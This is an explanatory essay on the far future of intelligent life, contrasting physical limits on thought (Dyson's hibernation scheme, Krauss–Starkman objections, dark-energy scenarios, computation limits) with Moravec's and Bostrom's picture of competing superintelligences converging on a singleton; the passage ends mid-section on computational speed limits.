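# Will the Far Future Be Limited by Physics or Dominated by Superintelligences That Consume One Another?

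## What are the two pictures of the far future, and what do they assume?

Physical eschatology studies what the known laws of physics imply about the distant future, over times much longer than the universe's present age of nearly 14 billion years. Its oldest idea is heat death, a final state in which everything has the same temperature and no engine can run. In *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, Ćirković traces heat death to the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz in 1854, and dates the modern subject to a 1969 paper by the astronomer Martin Rees and a few papers in the following decade. Much of this work concerns what stars, galaxies and black holes will do if nobody interferes with them. But in *Time without end* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that nobody can calculate the long-range future in detail without including life and intelligence, because intelligent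 beings may rearrange the universe for their own purposes.

There are two main pictures of that inhabited future. In the first, the laws of physics set the limits, and the open question is how long thought can last and how much of it there can be. In the second, powerful minds outgrow, merge with or destroy one another until only one remains, and its character determines everything else. These minds are usually superintelligences, which are minds or organized systems that far exceed humans at nearly every intellectual task. A superintelligence could be a machine, an altered descendant of human minds, or a whole society that acts as one.

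### Limits set by physics

The first picture assumes that technology has a ceiling. A civilization that survives long enough will learn to do whatever the laws of nature permit. After that, it is limited only by how much matter it can reach, how much energy that matter yields, and how cold its surroundings are. In *Our Next Billion Years*, an excerpt from his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that this makes the long-term future of life in some ways easier to analyze than the short-term one. Today's markets trade tens of thousands of resources, but life at the technological ceiling needs mainly ordinary matter, since it can rearrange the particles into anything else it wants.

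In the classic version of this picture, Dyson asked whether an ever-expanding universe freezes into permanent inactivity, whether life and intelligence can survive in it indefinitely, and whether they can keep communicating across growing distances. He answered "a no, a yes, and a maybe". The yes depends on a scheme for living ever more slowly on a finite store of energy.

Dyson stated most of his assumptions openly. One was that the laws of physics do not change, for which he had some evidence. About two billion years ago, a natural nuclear reactor ran in a uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon, and its neutrons used up most of one isotope of samarium. The rate at which that isotope captures neutrons depends on a delicate balance between nuclear and electrical forces. Dyson concluded from the isotope ratios left in the ore that the strengths of those forces cannot have drifted by more than a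 few parts in 10¹⁸ per year, though the test does not cover gravity.

Dyson also assumed that physicists already know the relevant laws, and he conceded that no experiment could support this. He assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain, not its particular molecules, so minds can move to whatever material suits a cold universe. If that is wrong, life needs warmth and liquid water, and it ends when the fuel for them runs out. In one sentence of his lectures, he also assumed that life is free to choose its own temperature so as to maximize its chances of survival. This assumption matters a great deal here because a being with hostile neighbors may not have that freedom.

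### Outcomes set by rivalry

The second picture owes most to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) argued that societies face evolutionary pressure as organisms do, and that those able to sustain the fastest expansion come to dominate. He expected machine societies to outpace human ones in space because machines need no air, gravity or decoration. He also argued that minds running as programs can share memories and skills, which wears away the boundaries between individuals. He envisioned a "super-consciousness" spreading out from the solar system and "converting non-life into mind". He thought it might meet others expanding toward it and possibly fuse with them.

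Competition begins with expansion, but as unclaimed territory becomes scarce, it shifts to using the same matter more finely. Moravec (1992) supported this argument with rough numbers in *Pigs in Cyberspace*. The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms. He allowed 10¹⁸ bits for a person together with a simulated body and surroundings, or 10²⁴ bits for a city of a million. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, the solar system would hold 10³⁰ such cities, far more than the 10²² stars he counted in the visible universe. Because reorganizing matter offers such large gains, whoever does it best could use everyone else's matter too.

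Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) uses the sharpest language of consumption. In it, former humans and former companies, free of Earth's laws, redesign themselves at will across the solar system. An entity that falls behind its neighbors is "likely to be eaten", and its space, materials, energy and useful thoughts then serve another's goals. Moravec expected the result to resemble pond life under a microscope, with specialists, parasites, and large entities that sometimes divide, rather than a sole survivor. Most conflicts would end in compromise, joint ventures or mergers, because long-lived beings with perfect memories have strong reasons to protect their reputations.

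The concept of the single survivor comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls it a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the major features of its domain. Bostrom thinks it "more likely true than not" that life originating on Earth will eventually form one, partly because human societies have been merging into larger units throughout history. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise does not intervene. But a world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach.

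The strong version of the second picture combines Moravec's competition with Bostrom's end state. Growth compounds, so a small lead becomes a large one, and an agency with a large enough lead can stop others from catching up. Whenever two such agencies meet, the process repeats on a larger scale, and the winner may last forever by taking modern surveillance and control to their limit. This assumes that rivals want the same matter and can reach each other, that the winner can hold together across whatever distances it rules, and that differences in power persist. Tegmark doubts the last assumption because he expects technologies to level off at the same physical limit long before two superintelligent civilizations meet.

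### Outgrowing, merging, conquering

Absorption here means one superintelligence taking over another's resources. It covers three processes that need different conditions and leave the absorbed superintelligence in very different states.

One superintelligence can outgrow another without attacking it, or having any contact with it beyond a shared frontier or market. In the economy Moravec described in 1992, minds trade their work for memory and computing time. Those that can't earn enough to sustain themselves shrink and disappear, while others expand into the space they leave. The losing minds keep their goals to the end but have fewer and fewer resources to pursue them.

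In a merger, both parties contribute something to the resulting mind. In an early essay, Moravec treats merging as a technical problem of translating between two ways of storing data, and he allows for selective mergers that transfer only some memories. Two superintelligences would also have to agree on what the combined mind should want, and each would have to trust the other's description of itself.

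Conquest overrides the loser's goals by force. It depends on the balance between attack and defense, and it can destroy part of what the attacker wanted.

Some cases could be hard to classify as either merger or conquest. Tegmark imagines two civilizations competing through ideas, with the more persuasive one spreading its goals through the other's territory at the speed of light. He calls that assimilation voluntary and thinks it leaves the assimilated better off. It looks like a merger under the definitions above if the persuaded side could have refused, and like conquest if the arguments worked by exploiting flaws in its reasoning.

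Absorption and singletons can also each occur without the other. Bostrom points out that a singleton could arise because all advanced cultures converge on the same values, or because a self-enforcing moral code spreads to everyone, and neither route requires anyone to lose anything. In Moravec's ecology, absorption is constant but there is no singleton.

### Two questions about the same future

Let L be the largest amount of thinking that physics permits in a region of space, and f the fraction of it that the inhabitants achieve. Dyson's question is about L, especially whether it is finite. The rivalry picture is about who controls the region, which affects f but cannot raise L.

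Both pictures could therefore be right. Rivals might fight or merge until one agency controls the whole neighborhood and then uses its remaining energy as carefully as thermodynamics allows. Physics alone might determine the outcome if technologies level off, no civilization can conquer another, and many separate civilizations face the same limits. Rivalry alone might determine it if the victor has wasteful habits or a goal that takes little thought, because it would then stop so far short of L that L's exact value would make no difference. Neither picture would be right if intelligent life dies out in the next few thousand years.

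The two questions are related. Bostrom notes that many singletons could coexist if they were too far apart to influence one another, so the number of possible survivors depends on how space behaves at large scales. Competition could in turn limit Dyson's freedom to choose a temperature, because a mind that slows down to save energy may become a tempting target for a neighbor that has not.

### Entropy and the price of a bit

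Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system are compatible with its overall appearance. Hot gas spread through a room has vastly more of these arrangements than a cold crystal. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, and in practice it rises whenever anything happens. Physicists can count entropy in bits, the unit of information, which is why the law applies to thinking as well as to steam engines. Dyson estimated that a person giving off 200 watts of heat at 300 kelvin produces about 10²³ bits of entropy in each one-second moment of awareness.

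Computers cannot escape this. A memory cell that holds either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0 regardless of its contents leaves one. The cell has lost a bit of entropy, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. The minimum heat is the Landauer limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. In today's intergalactic space, at 2.7 kelvin, it is about a hundred times smaller. A fixed store of energy is therefore enough to erase more bits the longer its owner waits for the universe to cool. The limit applies only to erasing information, so reversible computing, which never erases anything, can in principle use arbitrarily little energy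 per step.

Adams and Laughlin (1997) observe in *A Dying Universe* that an expanding universe keeps cooling, so it never reaches the constant temperature of Helmholtz's heat death. But the entropy in any patch of space that expands with the universe can stop rising. No work is possible after that either, and they call this outcome cosmological heat death.

### Expansion, dark energy and the horizon

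Galaxies that gravity does not hold together are moving apart at speeds proportional to the distance between them. The constant of proportionality is the expansion rate H, today about 70 kilometers per second for every megaparsec (3.26 million light-years). In the late 1990s astronomers discovered that the expansion is accelerating, and they call whatever causes this dark energy. The simplest candidate is the cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density never changes.

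That constancy decides the long run. In the standard model that Davis (2026), in *The Expanding Universe*, sets out, matter makes up about 30 percent of the universe's energy today and the cosmological constant 70 percent. If a is the size of the universe relative to its present size, and H₀ is the present expansion rate, then

H² = H₀² (0.3/a³ + 0.7)

As space expands, matter thins out and the first term shrinks toward zero, while the second stays constant. H therefore falls toward 70 × √0.7, or about 59 kilometers per second per megaparsec. It stays there forever if dark energy is constant, though some recent surveys have given reason to question that. At that rate, the distance between two galaxies not bound by gravity doubles about every 12 billion years.

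The steady acceleration of the universe's expansion creates a cosmic horizon, roughly 17 billion light-years away, beyond which no signal sent now can ever reach us. Davis calculates that galaxies whose light has stretched to about 2.8 times its original wavelength are crossing it now. Telescopes still show many galaxies that have already crossed, because their light left long ago, but we will never see them as they are today. Travelers moving slower than light can reach even less. The matter that travelers leaving now could reach is called the reachable universe.

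Dyson wrote before this discovery. In the universe he assumed, new galaxies keep coming into view and their number grows as the square of time. Ćirković explains in *Forecast for the Next Eon* that a cosmological constant instead creates a boundary that no communication can ever cross.

The horizon also has a temperature. Quantum theory predicts that an observer in an empty, steadily accelerating universe will detect faint thermal radiation, at what physicists call the de Sitter temperature:

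T = ħH / (2πk)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. With H at its final value of 59, this comes to about 2.3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The afterglow of the Big Bang, now at 2.7 kelvin, will cool to that level in a little over a trillion years, and from then on waiting no longer makes the surroundings colder. Erasing a bit at that temperature costs about 2 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, some 10³⁰ times less than in intergalactic space today. The price is minute, but it is not zero.

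### The standard forecast

The usual timeline combines calculations made before anyone knew that the universe's expansion was accelerating with one large correction. *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology* (Krauss and Scherrer, 2007) provides that correction. Within about 100 billion years, everything outside the Local Group, the small cluster that contains the Milky Way and Andromeda, will have passed beyond the horizon. An astronomer then would see one merged galaxy in an otherwise empty sky. Inside the group, gravity holds the galaxies together, so the older estimates still apply.

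| Years from now | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | Galaxy groups are isolated from one another | Krauss and Scherrer |
| 10¹⁴ | Ordinary star formation ends and the last long-lived stars burn out | Adams and Laughlin |
| 10¹⁵ | Passing stars have pulled planets like Earth away from their suns | Dyson |
| 10¹⁹ | Galaxies have flung most dead stars into space; perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the mass ends up in a central black hole | Adams and Laughlin |
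| 10³⁷ | Dead stars have dissolved, if protons decay | Adams and Laughlin |
| 10⁶⁵ | Black holes of stellar mass have evaporated | Adams and Laughlin |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | The largest black holes are gone; thin radiation and stray light particles remain | Adams and Laughlin |

Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes give off faint thermal radiation, which makes them lose mass and eventually evaporate. Their lifetime grows with the cube of their mass, so a black hole a trillion times heavier than the Sun lasts 10³⁶ times longer than one of the Sun's mass. This explains the long gap between the last two rows.

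The row for 10³⁷ years is the least secure, since no experiment has yet seen a proton decay. Dyson assumed that protons are stable and calculated that slow nuclear reactions would turn cold dead stars to iron by 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years. *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants from gravitational pair production* (Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom, 2024) argues that every dense object slowly evaporates, because curved space can create particles without a black hole's horizon. In its calculation, which treats a star as an opaque ball of uniform density, an object a hundred times less dense lasts a thousand times longer. Neutron stars would evaporate in about 10⁶⁸ years and white dwarfs later, but still before 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years, whether or not protons decay.

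## Could thinking beings survive for ever in an expanding universe?

Every source of energy in the standard forecast eventually runs out. Stars use up their fuel, their remnants cool, and black holes evaporate. Dyson nevertheless concluded that thinking beings could outlast all these sources on a finite store of energy that they never refill. His idea depends on the fact that infinitely many amounts can add up to a finite total. Someone who uses 1 unit of energy this year, half a unit next year, a quarter the year after, and so on will never use more than 2 units in total. The hard part is making energy use shrink this fast while the total amount of thinking still grows without limit.

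### Why cold minds think cheaply

Dyson needed a rule for how fast a mind could think at a given temperature, whatever its material, so he proposed the biological scaling hypothesis. It concerns a copy of a living creature, made quantum state by quantum state, in which every energy is 10 times smaller and the surroundings are 10 times colder. Dyson assumed that the copy would be alive, have the same experiences as the original, and do everything 10 times more slowly.

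The Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum systems change, makes this hypothesis plausible. It ties energy to rate of change, so a system whose energies all shrink by a factor of 10 passes through the same states 10 times more slowly. Dyson acknowledged that no experiment could test the hypothesis. The hypothesis applies to different creatures, each adapted to its own temperature, and not to an existing animal as it cools. A lizard's metabolism falls exponentially with its temperature, much faster than the hypothesis would suggest.

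If thinking speed is proportional to temperature T, the total amount of thought up to time t is

u = f ∫ T dt

Dyson called u subjective time and measured it in moments of consciousness. The constant f is 1/(300 kelvin-seconds), so a human at 300 kelvin has one moment per second.

Energy use follows from entropy. Each moment produces Q bits of entropy, where Q is Dyson's measure of a creature's complexity, about 10²³ for a person. Getting rid of that entropy as heat takes an energy of about kQT. Since moments arrive at the rate fT, the creature's power is kfQT², and its total energy use is

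E = kfQ ∫ T² dt

A person uses about 200 watts at 300 kelvin. An equally complex being at 150 kelvin would think half as fast on 50 watts, so each thought would use half as much energy.

### An endless supply of thought from a finite store

Suppose that a civilization cools as the universe ages, with its temperature falling as t^(−3/4). Let t₀ be the universe's age when the plan starts and T₀ the civilization's temperature then. Integrating T gives

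u = 4fT₀t₀ [(t/t₀)^(1/4) − 1]

which grows without limit. Integrating T² gives

E = 2kfQT₀²t₀ [1 − (t/t₀)^(−1/2)]

which never exceeds 2kfQT₀²t₀. The civilization's power at the start is kfQT₀², so living for ever costs as much energy as living at the starting rate for twice the universe's present age, or about 28 billion years.

The civilization's thoughts accumulate slowly. When the universe is 16 times its present age, the civilization will have had as many thoughts as it would have had in 55 billion years at full speed. It will reach nine times that number when the universe is 10,000 times its present age.

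Other cooling schedules work too. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney (2002) show that if the civilization's temperature falls as t^(−α), α must be more than 1/2 and at most 1. If α is above 1, the civilization slows down so fast that it has only finitely many thoughts, and if α is 1/2 or less, it needs infinite energy. It also can't cool faster than its surroundings. In the open universe that Dyson assumed, which has too little matter ever to halt the expansion, the background radiation eventually cools as 1/t, so an α of 3/4 works. In a flat universe containing only matter, the radiation cools as t^(−2/3), so α would have to be between 1/2 and 2/3.

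### Waste heat and hibernation

Continuous cooling fails for another reason. In empty space, a mind can get rid of heat only by radiating it, and radiators become much weaker as they cool. The power from an ordinary opaque surface falls as T⁴. Dyson calculated that a sufficiently transparent radiator does better, but even at best its power falls as T³. The heat that the mind produces falls only as T². However good the radiator is to begin with, at some temperature the mind will start producing heat faster than it can lose it. Dyson estimated that temperature as

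T_min ≈ (Q/N) × 10⁻¹² kelvin

where N is the number of electrons in the radiator. For all of humanity, with every electron in Earth's biosphere serving as the radiator, it is about 10⁻²¹ kelvin. A civilization stuck at this temperature uses energy at a constant rate, so any finite store will run out. It could lower the minimum by adding electrons or by becoming simpler, but its supply of matter is finite and a mind can lose only so much complexity before it stops being one.

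Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate, thinking in bursts and sleeping between them. While it sleeps, its radiator stays warm and keeps giving off heat from the last burst. If the mind is awake for a fraction g of the time, its average thinking speed is fgT and its average power is kfQgT². The minimum temperature becomes g times T_min, so it falls as the mind sleeps more.

The simplest plan lowers g in step with T, so that both fall as t^(−p). Total thought is then proportional to the integral of t^(−2p), which is infinite if p is at most 1/2. Total energy use is proportional to the integral of t^(−3p), which is finite if p is more than 1/3. Dyson chose p = 3/8, for which total thought again grows as t^(1/4).

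Under this plan, a civilization that lives at 300 kelvin today would cool to about 9.5 kelvin by the time the universe is 10,000 times its present age. It would be awake 3 percent of the time. On average, it would think a thousand times more slowly than today and use about 32,000 times less power. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity would need 6 × 10³⁰ joules from now to eternity, about what the Sun radiates in eight hours. A galaxy's energy could support a society 10²⁴ times more complex.

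### Krauss and Starkman's objections

Twenty years later, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999) that this plan fails in every expanding universe. They accepted the scaling law for the sake of argument and raised several separate objections.

They first argue that a civilization can collect only a finite amount of energy, even where the amount of matter and radiation within view grows without limit. Expansion thins out matter faster than machines can gather it. Gravity can pull matter in from far away, but in most universes any concentration of mass eventually stops attracting new material, because expansion overcomes gravity at large distances. The exception is a flat universe in which matter always dominates. Ever larger structures keep forming there, but they eventually collapse into black holes, along with anyone living in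 them.

Radiation is no easier to collect. A black hole could keep sweeping it up forever only if it started with about 10,000 times the mass of the visible universe. Krauss and Starkman also consider cosmic strings, which are hypothetical threads of concentrated energy left over from the early universe. A civilization might cut one and consume it from the loose end. But if strings can be cut, natural processes will cut them too, and black holes forming along the strings will eventually swallow them all.

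None of this refutes Dyson, who assumed a finite store of energy from the start. Krauss and Starkman estimate that the available energy could support beings with metabolisms like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years. But if their argument is right, a civilization can't live extravagantly for ever and can own only a limited number of particles, which matters for several of their other objections.

The temperature floor is much more damaging. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, radiation from the cosmic horizon warms any radiator that becomes colder than the de Sitter temperature. The consequence follows directly from Dyson's own formulas. Each moment of thought costs an energy of kQT, whether or not the mind sleeps between moments. If T can never be less than the de Sitter temperature T_dS, a store of energy E buys at most

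E / (kQT_dS)

moments. That number is enormous, but no sleeping schedule can make it infinite. Nor can the civilization live off the horizon's radiation, because keeping a body colder than its surroundings takes more energy than the body can extract by warming up. In a universe with a cosmological constant, then, the limit that physics sets on thought is finite. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, similar reasoning leads to a limit on computation of any kind.

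Hibernation works only if an alarm clock wakes the sleeper, and the sleeps become very long. With Dyson's choice of p, a single moment of consciousness will take about a year when the universe is 10³⁰ years old, and the mind will then have to sleep for some 30 million years. In a 1999 article for *Scientific American*, Krauss and Starkman describe a clock made of two small balls that drift toward each other and ring a bell when they collide. For a longer sleep, the balls must move more slowly. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from fixing both the position and the speed of a ball exactly, so at some point the balls are likely to miss. A clock that obeys Dyson's scaling law has a different problem, because its own complexity gives it a minimum temperature and a minimum power.

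Krauss and Starkman know of no clock design that would always stay above the quantum limit on finite energy, though they admit that someone might think of one. They argue more generally that any clock built from a finite number of particles will eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it. Failure is certain if the clock is equally likely to break in every sleep, but not if the chance shrinks quickly enough. A clock that fails with probability 1/n² in its nth sleep, starting with the second, has an even chance of running for ever. But the sleeps keep getting longer, and the usual way to make a machine more reliable is to add spare parts, which a civilization with a fixed supply of matter can't keep doing.

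The sleeper may also lose thermal contact with its surroundings. Krauss and Starkman calculate that each particle in a radiator will absorb only a finite number of background photons in all of future time. After the last one arrives, the radiator is no longer in thermal contact with anything. Dyson's formula for radiated power also breaks down once the typical wavelength of the heat radiation is much longer than the radiator. Further cooling then becomes very difficult unless the radiator grows.

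Krauss and Starkman's last objection is about memory. Reversible computing could in principle let thought use almost no energy, but only in a computer that stays in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings and never discards information. A civilization with finite matter has finite memory, so it must eventually erase old thoughts to make room for new ones. Erasure alone would not defeat Dyson's scheme, because he already assumed that every moment of thought produces Q bits of entropy, and the energy needed per bit keeps falling with temperature. Krauss and Starkman therefore add a more general argument. Each irreversible step leaves a system, including its fuel, in a lower energy state. A finite system has only finitely many such states, so it can take only finitely many irreversible steps.

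| Objection | Does it need a cosmological constant? | What else does it assume? |
|---|---|---|
| A civilization can collect only finite energy | No | Expansion is the same in every direction |
| Temperature has a floor | Yes | Dark energy never weakens |
| Alarm clocks fail | No | The supply of matter is finite |
| The radiator loses thermal contact | No | The radiator does not keep growing |
| A finite memory must erase | No, but it is fatal only if cooling stops | The mind keeps having new thoughts |
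| A finite system runs out of states | No | The system stays in a fixed volume |

Dyson did not accept this verdict, but some cosmologists quickly did. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*, for example, concludes that an eternal civilization appears impossible even in principle.

### Analog life

Dyson argued with Krauss and Starkman by email for two years. In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) concedes that they are right about digital life, which holds information in discrete states as a computer chip does. Such a system has a fixed gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Once the temperature is far below that gap, the system can't absorb or emit energy. It may still store information, but it can't process any. Dyson defines life as a material system that acquires, stores, processes and uses information, so by his definition the system is dead.

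He thought that analog life, which works with continuously varying quantities, could escape. His example was the intelligent cloud of space dust in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. Its grains interact through electric and magnetic forces. In the very cold future, each grain will be in its lowest internal state, but the grains will still move relative to one another, and that motion gives the cloud a temperature. The energies that hold the cloud together vary inversely with distance, so the cloud must expand as it cools.

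Dyson states that the number of quantum states open to each grain then grows as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size, R. This follows because the number of states is proportional to the volume in which the grain can move, multiplied by the cube of its typical momentum. The volume grows as R³. The grain's kinetic energy falls as 1/R, so its momentum falls as R^(−1/2) and the cube of its momentum as R^(−3/2), which leaves a product that grows as R^(3/2). If the cloud becomes 100 times wider, each grain has 1,000 times as many states, enough to hold about ten more bits. The cloud has no fixed gap between energy levels and never reaches a lowest level.

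The words "analog" and "digital" are a little misleading here, because the cloud's advantage comes from its growth. Dyson notes that Krauss and Starkman's argument is valid for devices confined to a fixed volume. Their original paper mentions a calculation, without showing it, which implies that a radiating system could keep cooling only if its density fell along with the expansion of the universe. Dyson's cloud meets this condition. *Scientific Eschatology* makes a similar point about entropy, which has no upper limit when a finite amount of energy spreads through an ever larger volume.

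It is unclear whether such a cloud could think. Krauss and Starkman responded that "over the long haul life is digital", and Krauss told the *New York Times* that nobody knows whether Dyson's kind of creature can exist. Dyson doesn't explain how the grains would stay together. Chance encounters gradually fling stars out of galaxies, and a cloud of interacting grains might lose its members in the same way. He also gives no design for the cloud's memory or alarm clock. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* (Vaas, 2006), a review of the debate, suggests that the clocks need not fail if life is analog, but nobody has worked this out. Dyson's reply considerably weakens the argument from finite states but does little to answer the engineering objections.

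Thinking with a cloud instead of a chip doesn't help against a cosmological constant. The horizon's radiation would warm both, and a cloud that kept growing would eventually become so large that the expansion of space pulled it apart. *The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not* (Overbye, 2002) reports that Dyson agreed with the gloomy view of life in a universe that accelerates for ever, and defended his scheme only for universes that don't. His remaining hopes were that the observations might be wrong, or that our descendants could rearrange galaxies to keep more of them within reach.

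### Accelerating universes that keep cooling

Dyson may have conceded too much, because acceleration alone doesn't create a temperature floor. The horizon's temperature is proportional to the expansion rate H, so there is a floor only if H stops falling. That depends on the type of dark energy. Physicists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1 exactly, and any dark energy with w below −1/3 can make the expansion accelerate.

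Freese and Kinney work out what happens for values of w between −1 and −1/3. If w is constant, H changes at the rate

dH/dt = −(3/2)(1 + w)H²

For w = −1 the right side is zero, and H stays constant. For any larger w, H eventually falls as 1/t, and so does the horizon's temperature. Dyson's hibernation plan needs the temperature of life to fall only as t^(−p), with p between 1/3 and 1/2. The surroundings therefore cool faster than the civilization needs to, so the civilization can have infinitely many thoughts on finite energy even though the expansion accelerates for ever.

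By Freese and Kinney's criterion, endless thought is possible if w is even slightly above −1, but not if it is exactly −1, as it is for a cosmological constant. Once dark energy dominated a universe with w = −0.99, the horizon's temperature would take roughly a trillion years to halve, and two trillion more to halve again. Over any period that astronomers could observe, this universe would look almost exactly like one with a cosmological constant, so they couldn't tell which future to expect from a measurement of w whose margin of error included −1.

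Freese and Kinney also consider quintessence, a form of dark energy in which a field spread through space slowly loses energy. If the field's energy varies as the field strength raised to a negative power n, the horizon's temperature falls as t^(−q), where q = |n/(4 − n)|. Endless thought requires q to be more than 1/3, so n must be less than −2. For example, n = −4 gives q = 1/2, which makes endless thought possible. If n = −1, q is only 1/5, and the universe cools too slowly even though its temperature falls toward zero. Freese and Kinney find the same result for a theory that explains acceleration by changing the equations of expansion instead of adding dark energy.

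Freese and Kinney also answer the argument from finite states. The longest wavelength that fits inside the horizon sets the lowest energy a quantum system can have. If the horizon keeps growing, longer wavelengths fit, and new states appear below the previous lowest energy. They call this idea speculative, and they doubt whether a system that gains states in this way is really finite. They also think quantum computers wouldn't change the outcome. Such computers might exponentially reduce the energy needed for a given amount of thinking, but an infinite energy requirement divided by a constant is still infinite.

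Another way to think forever does not require hibernation. Barrow and Hervik (2003), in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, study open universes that expand slightly faster in some directions than in others. If a civilization sends out light equally in all directions, the light moving along the faster directions stretches more and becomes colder, and the temperature difference can drive an engine. Barrow and Hervik show that the uneven expansion can persist, because the ratio of its uneven part to the average expansion settles at a constant value, which can be as small as one likes. The engine can power an unlimited amount of information processing even if its efficiency falls over time, as long as it falls slowly enough.

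Krauss and Starkman assumed an evenly expanding universe when they argued that recoverable energy is finite, so their analysis doesn't cover the uneven expansion that Barrow and Hervik consider. But Barrow and Hervik's calculation follows a region that grows with the universe, and they don't say how a civilization with finite matter would collect work across a region of unlimited size. Krauss and Starkman based their argument on this kind of collection problem.

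The idea also depends on space being infinite and on the universe not accelerating. A cosmological constant smooths out the unevenness exponentially fast. Barrow and Hervik expect information processing to end under stable forms of quintessence too. This only seems to contradict Freese and Kinney, because the two papers address different questions. Barrow and Hervik look for a source of work that never runs out, and acceleration removes the one they propose. Freese and Kinney ask whether a finite store of energy can last for ever if the beings using it keep cooling. Since Barrow and Hervik offer their view of quintessence only as an expectation, Freese and Kinney's explicit calculation is the better guide to whether the temperature can fall fast enough. Their calculation still relies on Dyson's untested scaling law and, like his scheme, needs a reliable alarm clock.

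### Would endless repetition be endless life?

Freese and Kinney accept Krauss and Starkman's conclusion that a civilization can store only a finite number of memories while the expansion accelerates, because it can't reach new material to build more memory. Freese and Kinney infer that life may be immortal although every individual is mortal. Krauss and Starkman thought the consequences were worse, and compared an eternity with finite memory to a prison.

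A machine with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 possible states. If each state determines the next one, the machine must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps, and after that it repeats the same cycle for ever. The same is true of a larger mind with finite memory, though its cycle can take longer. Moravec allowed 10¹⁸ bits for a person with a simulated body and surroundings, which gives about 10^(3 × 10¹⁷) states. At one state per second, a cycle through all of them would last far longer than the 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years that Dyson estimated dead stars would take to turn into iron. Boredom is therefore not a practical worry, but a mind that lived for ever with finite memory would still eventually run out of new states.

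Random events or information from outside could change the order of the machine's thoughts, but neither would give it more states. Krauss and Starkman also argue that the supply of outside information is finite, because expansion dilutes the universe's information in the same way as its matter.

By Dyson's measure of subjective time, u, such a mind would live for ever, because u counts repeated moments as well as new ones. His definition of life is harder to satisfy, because after the first cycle the mind never acquires information it hasn't already had and lost. In his 1979 paper, he called immortality with a finite memory "highly unsatisfactory", because the immortal being would eventually have to erase every trace of its origins. He hoped for a universe with "new information coming in, new worlds to explore".

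A mind that repeated the same cycle of states for ever would have only a finite number of different thoughts, because every cycle would contain exactly the same experiences. It would have no memory of earlier cycles, so the millionth would feel as fresh as the first, and one could argue that the repetition does no harm. Philosophers can disagree about whether repeating an experience adds value.

Dyson proposed an analog memory to avoid this. It would store information in a quantity such as the angle between two stars, which beings could measure to more and more digits as the universe expanded. The number of digits would grow only as the logarithm of time, but the number of different values they could express would grow as a power of time. Total thought in his plan grows only as t^(1/4), so with enough such angles there would always be more possible states than moments of thought, and no moment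 would have to repeat an earlier one.

Dyson's immortals could go on having new thoughts for ever, but they would remember a smaller and smaller share of them. Each time the universe's age increased 10,000-fold, their total thought would increase tenfold, but their memory would gain only the same fixed number of digits.

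## How much computation do the known laws of physics allow?

Physics limits how fast any computer can run and how much it can store, and sets the minimum energy it must use to erase information. The limits on speed and erasure come from quantum mechanics and thermodynamics, which physicists have tested thoroughly. The limits on storage are less settled. The largest figures come from black holes and depend partly on quantum gravity, the still missing theory that would unite quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity.

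One kilogram of matter makes a convenient test case. By E = mc², its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules.

### Speed

A computer performs an operation by moving from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from it. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least

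t = h / (4E)

to reach an orthogonal state, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels, each of which oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. If level n has energy Eₙ and weight pₙ, the overlap between the state at time t and the starting state is

S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−2πiEₙt/h)

and the two are orthogonal when S = 0. For any x that is not negative, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every level and adding up the results gives

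Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), applied this theorem to a kilogram of matter whose entire energy goes into computing and got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't change the total, because each processor slows down in proportion. This figure is for a system that flips back and forth between two states. Margolus and Levitin showed that a system passing through a long sequence of different states can go only half as fast, which would lower the limit to 2.7 × 10⁵⁰.

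Real machines are far slower than the limit allows because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles. Lloyd notes that working quantum computers already run as fast as the limit allows for the small energies with which their bits interact. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary atoms, storing one bit in each nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

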